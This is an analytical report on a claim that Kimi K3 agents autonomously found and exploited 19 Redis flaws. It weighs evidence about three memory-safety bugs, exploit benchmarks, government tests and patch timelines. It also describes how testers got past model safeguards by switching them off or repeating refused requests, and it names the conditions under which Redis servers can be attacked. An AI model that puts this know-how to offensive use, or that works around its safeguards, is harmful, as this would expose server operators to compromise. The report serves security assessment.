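An older page makes the second reading somewhat more likely. Redis (2026) lists the same entry under an April release, 7.8.6-260. If the entry was there from the start and refers to the July flaw, then Redis released 8.8.0 in May with a flaw it had already fixed in the April release. That would be surprising in the same month as a public warning about RedisBloom. An ordinary explanation is that the April fix was part of the work behind the May advisory and missed something. Redis may also have added the entry to the April page later, in which case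 the page is weak evidence of when the flaw was fixed.

Under either reading, Redis knew before Kimi K3's release that this part of the program had failed to check saved data properly. The public could have known too, since the notes were on Redis's website.

### TopK: a possible way round the May fix

The same commercial release notes list an integer overflow that can occur when Redis loads TopK structures. In an integer overflow, the result of a calculation is too large for the space set aside to hold it. Redis warned that this one could lead the program to use memory outside its block, but described the July flaw as the program releasing memory it should not. The two descriptions could refer to one mistake at different stages or to two mistakes in the same code.

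Some second-hand accounts say that the TopK exploit bypasses the fix for CVE-2026-25589, the RedisBloom flaw from May. Means doesn't make that connection and says only that the TopK issue is separate from the Streams and TDigest flaws. The connection is still plausible, because OSV's record shows that the fix changed the function that loads TopK structures. If that function still mishandled some input in July, Redis had recently revised it without catching every problem.

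A bypass of the May repair would put TopK in much the same position as Streams, except that a complete fix for Streams was already public in 8.8.0. TopK had no complete open-source fix to copy from, so a finder would have had to work out what that repair had missed.

### Whether the agents read a fix first

According to one second-hand account, the agents had web access and read a change that Redis had already merged into its code. This would considerably weaken the claim of discovery, at least for whichever flaw the change concerned. However, there is no known first-hand source for this, and neither Shou's quoted posts nor the reported parts of the prompt mention it.

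According to IBTimes UK, the agents downloaded the Redis source code, so they had some access to outside material. Depending on how they downloaded it, they may have been able to see a fix without browsing the web. Developers usually copy a project from GitHub with its full history, which includes old versions, newer branches and a short explanation of each change. If the agents copied the full history, rather than only the files for one version, they would have had the Streams check on their disk.

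More tellingly, The Hacker News reports that the researchers' own repository placed the Streams flaw in an "incomplete fix family" under CVE-2026-25589. The number was wrong, because Redis uses it for RedisBloom, but the label shows that by the time they published, the researchers saw the flaw as a leftover from the May repairs. The agents may have started with those repairs and looked for gaps, or they may equally have found the flaw first and looked up its history afterwards.

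There is no comparable sign for TDigest. The fix for 8.8.0 came out only after Shou's post, so the agents could not have learned of the flaw by comparing 8.8.0 with a newer release. They could have read the commercial release notes, which named the part of the program that contained the flaw, but nothing suggests that they did.

### Which of the flaws were zero-days

The table applies the loose and the strict sense of the word to the moment when Shou posted.

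| Flaw | Loose sense: no released fix | Strict sense: unknown to Redis |
|---|---|---|
| Streams | Yes in the older branches, no in 8.8.0 | No |
| TDigest | Yes, until 23 July | Probably not |
| TopK | Yes for open-source users, very probably until 17 August | Probably not |

The Streams flaw doesn't neatly fit the loose sense of "zero-day". Someone running Redis 8.6.4 had no fix within that branch but could have moved to 8.8.0, which didn't have the flaw. Calling it a zero-day is defensible from that user's point of view, but suggesting that no remedy existed would be misleading.

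The Streams flaw was not a zero-day in the strict sense, because the check in 8.8.0 shows that somebody working on Redis understood the mistake, even if Redis had overlooked the older branches. The TDigest and TopK flaws probably weren't either, because Redis said it had earlier reports and there are signs that it had been repairing the same code. For those two to qualify, Redis would have to be lying or badly confused about its own bounty records.

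Shou's first post used "0day" correctly in the everyday sense, because the TDigest flaw had no open-source fix. Readers who took the word to mean that Kimi K3 had found an unknown flaw were probably wrong.

### New to the world or new to the finder

A flaw that its maintainer already knows about can still be a real discovery for the person or model that finds it again. Redis's bounty reports were private, so if the agents had no other hints, the earlier reports didn't make their work any easier.

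Whether the maintainer knew about a flaw affects how soon people who run Redis can get a fix, but judging Kimi K3's ability depends on what information the agents had. Of the three flaws, the Streams flaw is the weakest evidence of that ability, because a complete fix was public and the researchers themselves linked the flaw to an earlier repair. The model may still have done something useful by noticing that the older branches were exposed, which Redis's own developers had apparently missed.

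TDigest is better evidence because there was no public fix to compare with, and the agents apparently went on to build a working exploit. But anyone who had read the May advisory knew that RedisBloom's loading code was a promising place to search, and the commercial notes narrowed the search further. The find is therefore less impressive than one in a part of Redis that nobody had reason to suspect.

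The case that the TopK flaw was unknown depends on when the researchers found it. Their claim to have broken 8.8.1, which The Stack reported, came after Redis's patches. They could have studied Redis's new repairs to RedisBloom for clues if they found the flaw after the patches, but not if they found it during the earlier runs on 8.8.0.

Redis could settle its side of the dispute by publishing the date of each bounty report, without names. A report dated before 16 July would show that the reporter found the flaw before Moonshot released Kimi K3 to the public.

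To show how Shou's agents found the flaws, which the dates would not reveal, the researchers would have to release the session logs. These should record the files and web pages that the agents opened before they first suspected each flaw. If an agent opened the Streams fix and then turned to 8.6.4, it was following published information. If it found the TDigest flaw through the code and its own failed tests, the discovery was independent, even if Redis already had a record of the flaw.

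Even without the logs, other researchers could run a cleaner test by giving Kimi K3 the 8.8.0 source code, with no project history or web access, and seeing whether it finds the TDigest flaw. Moonshot released the model before Shou published the exploits, so its original weights could not contain them. Success would show that the model can find the flaw unaided, but not that it did so in July.

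## Whether there were nineteen flaws, and what the 27 minutes measure

A test of that kind would cover one flaw, and Shou claimed 19. The published material documents three, so nobody outside Shou's group has been able to check the other 16. The number without public evidence may be slightly higher, because Shou counted 19 zero-days in Redis 8.8.0, but MITRE lists the Streams flaw as affecting only earlier versions. Unless Shou was counting loosely and included the older branches, at most two of the documented flaws, TDigest and TopK, can be among the 19. That leaves 17 without public evidence, or 18 if the researchers found the TopK flaw only after the 90-minute run.

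### How a count can grow

Fuzzing produces a list of crashes, and someone then has to work out how many separate mistakes caused them. Memory errors make this hard because the program often crashes some time after the mistake. In the TDigest flaw, Redis writes past the end of a block of memory, and the effect depends on what is stored there. One input might crash the server at once and another later, in an unrelated part of the program, so a tool that sorts crashes by where the program stopped would list two flaws. Agents working in parallel can also find the same mistake and describe it in different words.

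Careful people can disagree about where one flaw ends and the next begins. For example, the notes that Releasebot copied for Redis's October change to RedisBloom's loading code list four kinds of bad input in four kinds of data structure. A researcher could reasonably report this as one flaw or four, or as many as 16 if every combination was faulty.

Many real crashes also give a logged-in attacker little power they don't already have, so Valkey no longer issues advisories for them. Olson and colleagues report that Valkey shipped almost three dozen security-related fixes alongside its seven advisories in the first eight months of 2026, or about five fixes per advisory. At that ratio, about four of 19 genuine bugs would be serious enough for an advisory. The comparison with another project is rough, but it shows that Shou could have had 19 real bugs and only a handful of dangerous ones.

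Some candidates turn out not to be bugs. When Valkey's maintainers search their own code with language models, one model proposes bugs and a second tries to refute each one, then tries to reproduce those it can't refute. A person sees a candidate only if it comes with a test that reliably crashes the program. Most candidates fail verification, often because the first model missed code that already handles the problem. Shou has not said publicly whether the 19 had passed any similar check.

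A count of "zero-days" can also include flaws that the maintainer already knows about. Redis said it already knew about all three documented flaws, but that is weak evidence about the rest. If Redis knew about only half of the 19, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that it knew about both of two flaws picked at random. The published flaws were probably not a random sample, because researchers tend to publish the flaws they can exploit, and other people may be most likely to find and report those same flaws.

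None of this makes 19 implausible. By September, Valkey's maintainers had found 34 real bugs in Valkey, which shares much of its code with Redis, and in three add-on modules. Redis has also kept finding similar errors. In November it fixed another memory error in loading saved data, which affected only servers with certain modules. There were clearly plenty of bugs left to find, but Valkey's maintainers ran repeated audits with several leading models, while Shou claimed 19 flaws from 90 minutes with one model.

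### No list has appeared

Means offered on 27 July to review any further findings. As of early December, the researchers do not appear to have published a list of the 19 claimed flaws, and Redis has not announced that it received one.

Without a list of the flaws Shou claimed, nobody can tell whether later Redis fixes addressed them. Fame Systems credited the August updates to Shou's claim, but gave no evidence except that the updates came afterwards. They fixed various problems, including one that let an attacker bypass certificate checks and impersonate another user, and some of these may have been among those Shou claimed.

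There is no public sign that Shou's agents found the most tempting candidate, CVE-2026-81934, though they could have. This use-after-free in Redis's handling of encrypted connections was serious, and *VA-26-239-01* (2026), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists version 8.8.0 as affected. Several other parties have a better claim to it. Debian's *CVE-2026-81934* treats it as the same flaw that Valkey fixed on 21 July, and Olson and colleagues describe finding a matching bug in their own AI audits. CISA's references point to the work of a security group other than Bera Buddies. In Redis's advisory, Lakhani wrote that Redis had "identified and remediated" the flaw, without mentioning Shou or Kimi K3.

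The October change to RedisBloom is a weaker candidate. It affects the part of the program that had the TDigest and TopK flaws, so it might well cover something the agents had noticed. But the release notes don't name a finder, and Redis had good reason to review that code after three months of trouble.

The researchers could have protected users and still proved their count. A common method is to publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short fingerprint computed from its text. The hash reveals nothing about the flaws, but anyone can use it later to check that the published list is unchanged. News accounts of Shou's posts mention no such hash. Without one, a list published now would be less convincing, because the researchers could have filled it with flaws that Redis has fixed since July.

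A private report would also have let Redis confirm how many of the entries were real, how many were distinct and how many it already knew about, without publishing details of any that were still unfixed.

### What 27 minutes adds up to

If all 32 agents worked for the full 27 minutes, the total is 32 × 27 = 864 agent-minutes, or 14.4 agent-hours. This is an upper limit, because some agents probably started late, finished early or waited for others.

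The useful work may have taken much less than 14.4 hours of agent time. Moonshot said its earlier swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. If that upper figure applied here, one agent could have done the job in about two hours, and most of the 14.4 hours would have gone on waiting, repeated work and dead ends. But a swarm may be better suited to finding flaws than to most jobs, because 32 agents can search different parts of a program at once and only one has to be looking in the right place.

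Shou did not say how many agents the 90-minute run used. If it also used 32, it took at most 48 agent-hours, or about two and a half for each of the 19 claimed flaws. If we count only the two documented flaws that were present in 8.8.0, the maximum is 24 agent-hours per flaw.

It is hard to say how impressive these figures are, because nobody has published how long the same task takes a person. A specialist who knew Redis well might have found the TDigest flaw in an afternoon or missed it for weeks.

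### What the clock may leave out

Shou's 27 minutes don't include choosing the target, which takes skill. Redis was a promising choice after the May advisory. Shou may also have tried K3 on other programs without success. Shou did report a success against Telegram, but people rarely announce failures, so the public record would look much the same whether K3 succeeded against two programs out of two or two out of twenty.

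The same problem applies to repeated attempts on Redis. A language model that fails at a job on one run may succeed on the next with the same instructions. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* runs on average. The table shows the average total effort, assuming a failed run takes as long as a successful one.

| Share of runs that succeed | Average number of runs | Elapsed time | Agent-hours, at most |
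|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 27 minutes | 14.4 |
| 1 in 4 | 4 | 1.8 hours | 57.6 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 4.5 hours | 144 |
| 1 in 50 | 50 | 22.5 hours | 720 |

The success rate matters a great deal in judging how good the model is, but less in judging the risk to Redis users. Even at one success in 50, an attacker who could pay for enough computing would have a working exploit within a day.

The 27 minutes may also leave out the work of making the exploit reliable. According to @IT, the published code is designed to stop safely if an attempt fails, so the user can try again, and the researchers supplied helper programs and instructions with it. A first working exploit is often much rougher. Shou didn't specify in the posts whether the 27 minutes ended at the first success or at the finished version. The time also excludes the exploits for the three older versions. The one for 6.2.22 has to be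 adjusted to how the user built Redis, so somebody had to work out and document that adjustment.

The public dates set a firmer limit on how long the work took than Shou's own timing does. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, and the exploit code was public by the 23rd. Unless Shou had early access, all the work with K3 fitted into about a week, including failed runs, human corrections and tidying up. Even a week would be quick for producing working exploits against four versions of a major database. This limit excludes any work Shou's group did before the 16th, such as finding promising code with an older model.

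### How much a person may have helped

"Autonomous" can describe very different divisions of labour. The levels below run from the most human help to the least.

| Level | What the person supplies | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The flaw itself | Explains the code and helps to write the exploit |
| Guided search | A hint, such as a suspicious function or an earlier fix | Confirms the flaw and builds the exploit |
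| Fixed pipeline | A target and a planned sequence of steps | Carries out each step |
| Single instruction | A target, a goal and perhaps some general methods | Plans the work, finds a flaw and exploits it |
| Open brief | Only a general goal | Chooses the target as well |

Shou's prompt, as IBTimes UK reported it, fits the "single instruction" level. It can't have been an "open brief" because Shou chose the target.

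Humans may have contributed more than the prompt. Heavy supervision during the run is unlikely, because nobody can read the output of 32 agents closely in 27 minutes. But someone could have given the coordinating agent a well-timed hint in seconds, and the 27 minutes would not include any help given before timing began, such as improving the prompt after a failed run.

The level may also differ between flaws. "Guided search" is a serious possibility for the Streams flaw, because the researchers linked the flaw to an incomplete earlier fix. Telling the agents to look for gaps in the May repairs would have been a substantial hint. If the agents found the earlier fix themselves, it made their job easier, but they were still working from a single instruction. There is no sign that a person gave a hint for the TDigest flaw, so the 27-minute exploit is the best candidate for largely independent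 work.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, judged the account plausible but unverified. The best reply is that "unverified" understates the public evidence, which is much stronger than for most unverified claims about AI. Shou released working code, and Redis accepted that the flaws were real and shipped fixes for two of them within days.

The reply is right about the result, but it doesn't establish who or what did the work. Shou has years of experience finding flaws and could have supplied the difficult parts, and the finished code would look the same. The Alliance's verdict therefore still holds for the number of flaws, the times and Kimi K3's autonomy, which The Hacker News also treated as unconfirmed. Of these three claims, autonomy has the strongest case for "plausible", because the prompt is public and the time was short.

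### Evidence that would settle it

Session logs would settle most of this only if they covered every run on Redis, because the log of one successful run would leave out the failed runs.

Shou's bill for using K3 would be a useful check on the logs. Shou must have used a hosted version, so the host should have records of how much the account used that week. If it used about as much as one 27-minute run and one 90-minute run would, there were few failed attempts, but if it used fifty times as much, the 27 minutes were the best result of a long campaign. Shou could publish the bill without revealing anything about the flaws. It would also show what the exploit cost, which none of the news accounts report and which matters more than the time for judging how many people could afford to do the same.

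The strongest evidence would be an independent replication. Chaos Labs knew of none in July, and nobody appears to have published one by early December. The separate proof of concept for the TDigest flaw confirms that the flaw is exploitable, but it didn't test K3. Valkey's audits come closer to a replication, since they show that language models can find many real bugs in closely related code. But Olson and colleagues don't name the models or say how long each search took, and they describe finding bugs and reproducing crashes, not building exploits.

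A repeat test would need many runs, because one failure would prove little. If K3 succeeds one time in ten, testers would need 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. At 27 minutes each, the runs would take about 13 hours, so time would not prevent this. The testers should use K3's original weights, which predate the published exploits.

Choosing the target is harder. Redis 8.8.0 is now a poor one, because its flaws are well known and a tester might give the answer away through the wording of the prompt. A better target would be a version of Redis or Valkey with serious flaws that the maintainers know about but have not yet disclosed. The maintainers could mark the results against their private records, and the agents would have no published fix to find. Testers would have to keep the agents off the internet and delay publishing until the fixes were out. Redis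 is well placed to help, since its bug bounty programme supplies it with such flaws.

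## How the claim fits other tests of Kimi K3

Several groups tested Kimi K3 on other targets in the weeks after its release. On 23 July, the day Redis released its patches, British and American government testers reported that K3 had failed to complete an exploit for any of 41 known flaws in Chrome, a result that seems hard to reconcile with Shou's claim.

### The government assessment

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested how well K3 could turn a known flaw into an exploit and how far it could get in attacking a simulated company network. According to NIST, the agencies could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted. Their estimate of K3's overall cybersecurity ability therefore comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

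*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description and the developers' fix. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. A program checks the result against 16 milestones, from running the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The program repeats each check under changed conditions and counts only what works every time.

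The agencies compared K3 with the leading American models and with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had been the strongest in cybersecurity among those with downloadable weights. The Decoder gives the exact scores.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
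| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 scored 32.2 per cent without completing any exploit, so the score evidently includes partial progress. If the 16 milestones count equally, K3 reached an average of about five per flaw, the same number as there are for reaching the faulty code and showing that it misbehaves. K3 may have got much further on a few flaws, but the average suggests that it can often cause a crash and then struggles to exploit it.

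The network test covers about 20 machines, and the agencies estimate that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, then steals passwords, spreads between machines and finally takes data. The news site TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that stops at step 17 has probably done less than half the work. The network has deliberate weaknesses, and nobody defends it.

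K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. A tester who published only that run could truthfully have said that K3 had taken over a company network by itself, although its average run got only about halfway through. Shou's 27-minute figure may likewise come from an unusually good run. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so ten attempts are too few to estimate closely how often K3 would complete the attack.

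### Willingness

The 76.2 per cent figure doesn't represent what an ordinary customer would get, because the agencies had switched off the American models' safeguards. K3 attempted the same work despite its safeguards, which fits Shou's word "willing".

But other models with downloadable weights were willing too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published shortly before the K3 weights came out, reports that safeguards barely impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused, and the testers just asked again. Shou said K3 was the first model both capable and willing. If so, capability must have set it apart, but the ExploitBench result casts doubt on its capability.

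### What zero out of 41 rules out

If K3 has the same probability *p* of success on each flaw, its chance of failing on all 41 is (1 − *p*)⁴¹. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 7 per cent, so the result rules out only success rates above about 7 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If exploiting Redis is exactly as hard as exploiting V8, the same limit applies to Redis.

At a 7 per cent success rate, K3 would need about 14 runs on average to get one working exploit. If each run took 27 minutes, that would take about six and a half hours. Even at 1 per cent, the average would be 100 runs, or 45 hours, which fits into the week between K3's release and the publication of the exploit code. The ExploitBench result is therefore compatible with K3 having written a Redis exploit that week.

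It is much less compatible with K3 having done so at the first attempt. The published code also exploits three different flaws. If K3 had a 7 per cent chance with each, its chance of exploiting all three at the first attempt would be about one in 3,000. Either Shou's group made many attempts, people helped, or Redis was a much easier target than V8.

### Why Redis is probably easier

V8 runs code from untrusted web pages on billions of devices, so Google has given it unusually strong defences, including a sandbox meant to contain the damage from a memory error. Lee and Brumley left all of these defences switched on. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for each of these flaws, even though they are already public. Redis has no comparable sandbox around the data it stores, so an attacker who corrupts its memory has to get past only the operating system's general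 defences.

A score of zero was also normal for good models until shortly before K3 came out. In May, Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models, and none completed an exploit in the standard set-up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one when they ran it through OpenAI's own programming tool. Only Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not on general release, succeeded regularly, exploiting 18 of the 41 flaws.

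Some models that fail on V8 can occasionally write working exploits for other, easier programs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Anthropic's models on ExploitBench and on ExploitGym, a broader benchmark with 898 flaws in many programs. Claude Opus 4.6 completed no exploits in ExploitBench. In ExploitGym it succeeded 15 times (about 2 per cent) with the intended flaw, and 36 times (about 4 per cent) when exploits of a different flaw are included. For these runs, the testers had turned off some defences that a normal system would use.

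ExploitBench also tests only half of what Shou claimed, because the model doesn't have to find the flaw. Results from Moonshot's earlier models show how much the ability to find flaws can differ from the ability to exploit them. In the standard set-up, Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 of the 41 V8 flaws but got no further with any of them. Yet its predecessor, K2.5, had found ten unknown flaws in Chrome when Liu, Shou and colleagues ran it in AgentFlow.

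The 32 agents may have helped with the search more than with the exploit. ExploitBench uses a single agent, and when Lee and Brumley added prompts during the run, GPT-5.5 got past the crash stage on 22 flaws instead of 13 and K2.6 on three instead of none. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight. The number of completed exploits hardly changed for any model.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain how K3 could be close to the best American models in general but far behind them at writing exploits. A US government adviser had accused Moonshot of this practice, saying it trained K3 on the output of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for attack code, so that output would contain few examples of such code. The explanation fits the scores but depends on an unproven allegation. Whatever the cause, K3's high scores in other fields are poor evidence that it could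 exploit Redis.

### Two tests closer to the Redis claim

The security company Irregular ran K3 on its own machines and tested it on three sets of problems for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The most relevant set is FrontierCyber, in which a model looks for flaws in real software without a fixed path to follow. K3 made progress but had no verified successes. This is more direct evidence against Shou's claim than the ExploitBench result, because K3 had to find flaws as well as show that they mattered. Irregular doesn't say how many targets it used or how often K3 tried each, so readers can't calculate a limit on the success rate. The targets may also have been harder than Redis.

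K3 did much better on narrower tasks, some of which involved memory errors. Irregular found it particularly good at adapting published exploit techniques, working out why an attempt had failed, and building its own tools. A model with those strengths might do well on Redis, where similar flaws had recently become public, but fail on a target where none had.

The security researcher Matt Suiche gave an agent running on K3 a harder job. The security company Calif had challenged others to rebuild its exploit for a known flaw in the kernel, or core, of Apple's macOS. The agent worked on this for about 43 hours over five days between 28 July and 5 August. By the end it could alter protected parts of the system, but it never gained full control. The agent wrote the public account, *Calif MIE, Part I*, under the byline Twinkle.

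An agent's description of its own work deserves some caution, though this one is easier to believe because it reports a failure. The 43 hours are about three times the most agent time that Shou's 27-minute run could have used, even without counting the sub-agents that Suiche's agent also used. Apple's kernel, like V8, is heavily defended, and K3 again got only part of the way.

Twinkle also reports that Suiche left the technical choices to the agent but told it to think harder, to look at the crash logs and to give up on a dead end. Telling an agent that it has reached a dead end can save it hours, though many researchers would sincerely call the work autonomous. Shou's account does not rule out similar remarks.

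### Many attempts or more human help

Benchmark testers report every failure, but Shou may not have. If K3 could exploit only 5 per cent of programs, someone who tried it on 20 would still have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success to announce.

Repeated attempts on a fairly easy target would therefore explain the Redis exploits without any hidden human help. This explanation assumes only that K3's results vary widely from run to run and that several people were finding the same Redis flaws at about that time, and there is independent evidence for both.

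Help from an expert such as Shou would explain the exploits equally well, and Irregular's result makes such help more likely. The tests don't rule out that K3 worked without expert help, but they make it unlikely that K3 found and exploited an unknown flaw at the first attempt with no help beyond the prompt.

### Earlier AI finds in Redis

AI had found serious flaws in Redis at least twice before Kimi K3 existed. Wiz's *CVE-2025-62507* credits one to Big Sleep, an agent that Google DeepMind built with Project Zero, Google's security research team. The flaw was in a command for handling streams, and Redis fixed it in version 8.2.3. The public record, OSV's *CVE-2025-62507* (2025), dates from 4 November 2025 and says only that the flaw might let an attacker run code, without claiming a working exploit.

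The other find is a closer match. Xint Code, a tool that its developer Theori describes as autonomous, found a use-after-free that had been in Redis since version 7.2.0. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw had gone unnoticed through several security reviews over more than two years. The team behind the tool used the flaw to run commands on a Redis server at the ZeroDay.Cloud competition in London in December 2025. Redis released fixes on 5 May 2026, the same date as the public record, OSV's *CVE-2026-23479* (2026). The full technical account was public by June.

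An AI tool had found a way to take over a Redis server seven months before Shou's posts. That makes it easier to believe that K3 could do something similar, but it weakens any suggestion that the Redis work was unprecedented. People or agents working on another Redis exploit could also have learned from the published account.

Xint Code's result is better evidence of discovery than Shou's. The team showed its exploit at a public contest, Redis credited it in the May advisory, and the details came out after the fix. There is no sign that Redis already knew of the flaw. But neither case shows how much the AI did on its own. The Hacker News credits Xint Code's tool with finding the flaw and the team with demonstrating the exploit, which leaves open how much of the exploit people wrote.

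### OpenAI's Linux runs

By October 2026 such work was being done on a much larger scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that OpenAI used agents running on an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel. The agents listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them, and a third group wrote 1,169 working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Many of these relied on the same flaws, so OpenAI grouped them and counted 948 distinct exploits. The run cost $1,213,430.

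OpenAI reported how many candidates failed, how many exploits were duplicates and what the work cost, all of which are missing from Shou's count of 19. It also reported that in an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check. An agent can therefore be wrong about which flaw it exploited even when the exploit works. That problem doesn't affect the three Redis flaws, because Redis identified them itself from the published material, but it could affect the rest of the 19.

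Shou disclosed more than OpenAI on other points, naming a model that anyone can now download and publishing code that anyone can run. OpenAI described its process in detail but did not name its model and kept the technical details private for safety reasons, leaving outsiders much less with which to check the exploits. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* complains that OpenAI's report reads like marketing.

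The Linux run is also relevant to Redis's complaint about duplicates. When OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days, 61 of the 948 flaws already had fixes in the main Linux code, 43 had fixes on the way, and people were publicly reporting or discussing another 299. Together these make up 43 per cent of the flaws. Hackaday attributes the fixes to other contributors. OpenAI ran into this much overlap even though it spent over a million dollars on an unreleased model, so it is not surprising that Shou's group did too.

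OpenAI had done a smaller run in July, the month of the Redis claim. Enter.co's *OpenAI* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading public model at the time, produced 166 Linux exploits for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. These exploits needed an account on the machine, so they are not equivalent to an attack on Redis over a network. But they show that a leading model could already write many exploits for major software. A weaker model writing a few for Redis in the same month would be consistent with that.

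### How far K3 was behind

The gap between K3 and the leading models helps in judging this. In July, AISI estimated that the best models with downloadable weights matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It said it had probably underestimated the downloadable models slightly, because it had not tuned its test set-up for them. The estimate covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in both government tests.

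A lag of four to seven months would put K3 roughly level with the leading closed models of December 2025 to March 2026. Xint Code took over a Redis server at the start of that period, so its team must have used models no newer than that. K3 was therefore probably good enough for the job with an equally good set-up. It had not made the large jump that AISI saw in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the V8 results reflect that.

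The gap did not close over the following months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months on 16 October, by which time GLM-5.3 was the strongest downloadable model in cybersecurity. But both groups of models were improving quickly. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Shou's group may also have started from a public fix when it exploited the Streams flaw. Firefox, however, has strong defences of its own, and K3 had failed against that kind of target in July.

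## How exposed users were, and the decision to publish

By 23 July, anyone could download working exploits for four versions of Redis. Each user's risk depended mainly on who could log in to their server and how soon a fix arrived.

### Who was at risk

An attacker needs a login and permission to use RESTORE. The four exploits that The Hacker News reviewed also require permission to run scripts on the server. The TDigest and TopK flaws affect only servers that run RedisBloom, which users have to add themselves in versions before Redis 8.

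MITRE's description of such access as "unusual" is fair where an administrator has given each program its own account with only the commands it needs. But a new Redis server starts with a single default account that can use every command, and many applications log in with that account. Someone who breaks into such an application can often find the database password in its settings and use it to run RESTORE. The exploits would then let the intruder move from the application to the machine that runs the database. Hosting companies have a different problem, because they give their customers a login.

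The login requirement offers no protection where Redis runs without a password. Wiz counted about 330,000 Redis servers reachable from the internet in October 2025, and about 60,000 of them had no password. Most of those 60,000 probably had the Streams flaw in July, since it affects every version before 8.8.0. The published code covers only a few of those versions.

Criminals had been taking over open, passwordless Redis servers for years by much simpler methods, so the new exploits added fairly little danger for those servers. They mattered more for servers that had a password but gave the application's account full powers. A stolen password would previously have exposed the data on those servers, and now it could also give an attacker control of the machine.

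### Two scores for the same error

Redis and Valkey share the code that contains the Streams flaw, but the security company Mondoo lists the flaw's severity as 7.5 out of 10 for Redis and 8.8 for Valkey.

Both scores come from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that adds a figure for the possible damage to a figure for the ease of attack. The damage figure is the same in both records, 5.87. For an attack over a network that needs no action by the victim, the ease of attack is

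8.22 × 0.85 × *complexity* × *privileges* × 0.85

The complexity value is 0.77 if the attack is easy to carry out and 0.44 if it is hard. The privileges value is 0.62 if the attacker needs an ordinary login and 0.85 if not. The formula adds the two figures and rounds the total up to the next tenth. For comparison, the table includes CVE-2026-81934, the flaw in encrypted connections that Redis fixed in August, which an attacker can exploit without a login.

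| Flaw | Complexity | Login needed | Ease of attack | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streams, Redis record | High | Yes | 1.62 | 7.49 | 7.5 |
| Streams, Valkey record | Low | Yes | 2.84 | 8.71 | 8.8 |
| Encrypted connections, Redis | Low | No | 3.89 | 9.76 | 9.8 |

The difference between 7.5 and 8.8 therefore comes entirely from whether the attack is judged to be hard. Under the CVSS rules, an attack is hard if its success depends on conditions the attacker can't control. @IT reports that the exploits depend heavily on how Redis has arranged its memory, and that the one for 6.2.22 has to be adjusted to the way the user built the program. Both facts support rating the attack as hard.

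But @IT also reports that the exploits for 7.4.9 and 8.6.4 work without special settings against the official standard images, the ready-made copies of Redis that many people install. An attacker can download the same image and practise on it, so "low" is the better rating for those users. "High" suits people who built Redis themselves or run a Linux distributor's version.

The choice mattered less in practice than the gap suggests, because CVSS labels everything from 7.0 to 8.9 "high". Neither base score reflects the published exploits.

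### When the fixes arrived

The table shows the first open-source Redis versions with fixes for the three flaws.

| Branch | Version | Released | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 6.2.23 | 23 July | Streams |
| 7.2 | 7.2.15 | 23 July | Streams |
| 7.4 | 7.4.10 | 23 July | Streams |
| 8.2 | 8.2.8 | 23 July | Streams, TDigest |
| 8.4 | 8.4.5 | 23 July | Streams, TDigest |
| 8.6 | 8.6.5 | 23 July | Streams, TDigest |
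| 8.8 | 8.8.1 | 23 July | TDigest (8.8.0 already had the Streams fix) |
| 8.8 | 8.8.2 | 17 August | Probably TopK |
| 8.10 | 8.10.1 | 17 August | Very probably TopK |

Redis's release notes don't link the TopK fix in 8.10.1 to the July claims. But the fix affects the code that cleans up TopK structures, which is consistent with a flaw in releasing memory, and the notes for 8.10.0 list no such fix. CISA dates both 8.10.1 and 8.8.2 to 17 August. Because 8.8.2 was released in the same batch, it presumably contains the TopK fix too.

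No release fixed the TopK flaw until 25 days after version 8.8.1. Redis had reviewed published material on the flaw by 27 July, so attackers could have used that material for at least 21 of those days.

Upgrading to the newest version probably didn't help during that time. According to endoflife.date's *Redis*, a list of software support dates, Redis released 8.10.0 on 29 July, two days after its statement on the Kimi K3 claims. Anyone who upgraded that day probably had to wait another 19 days for the TopK fix.

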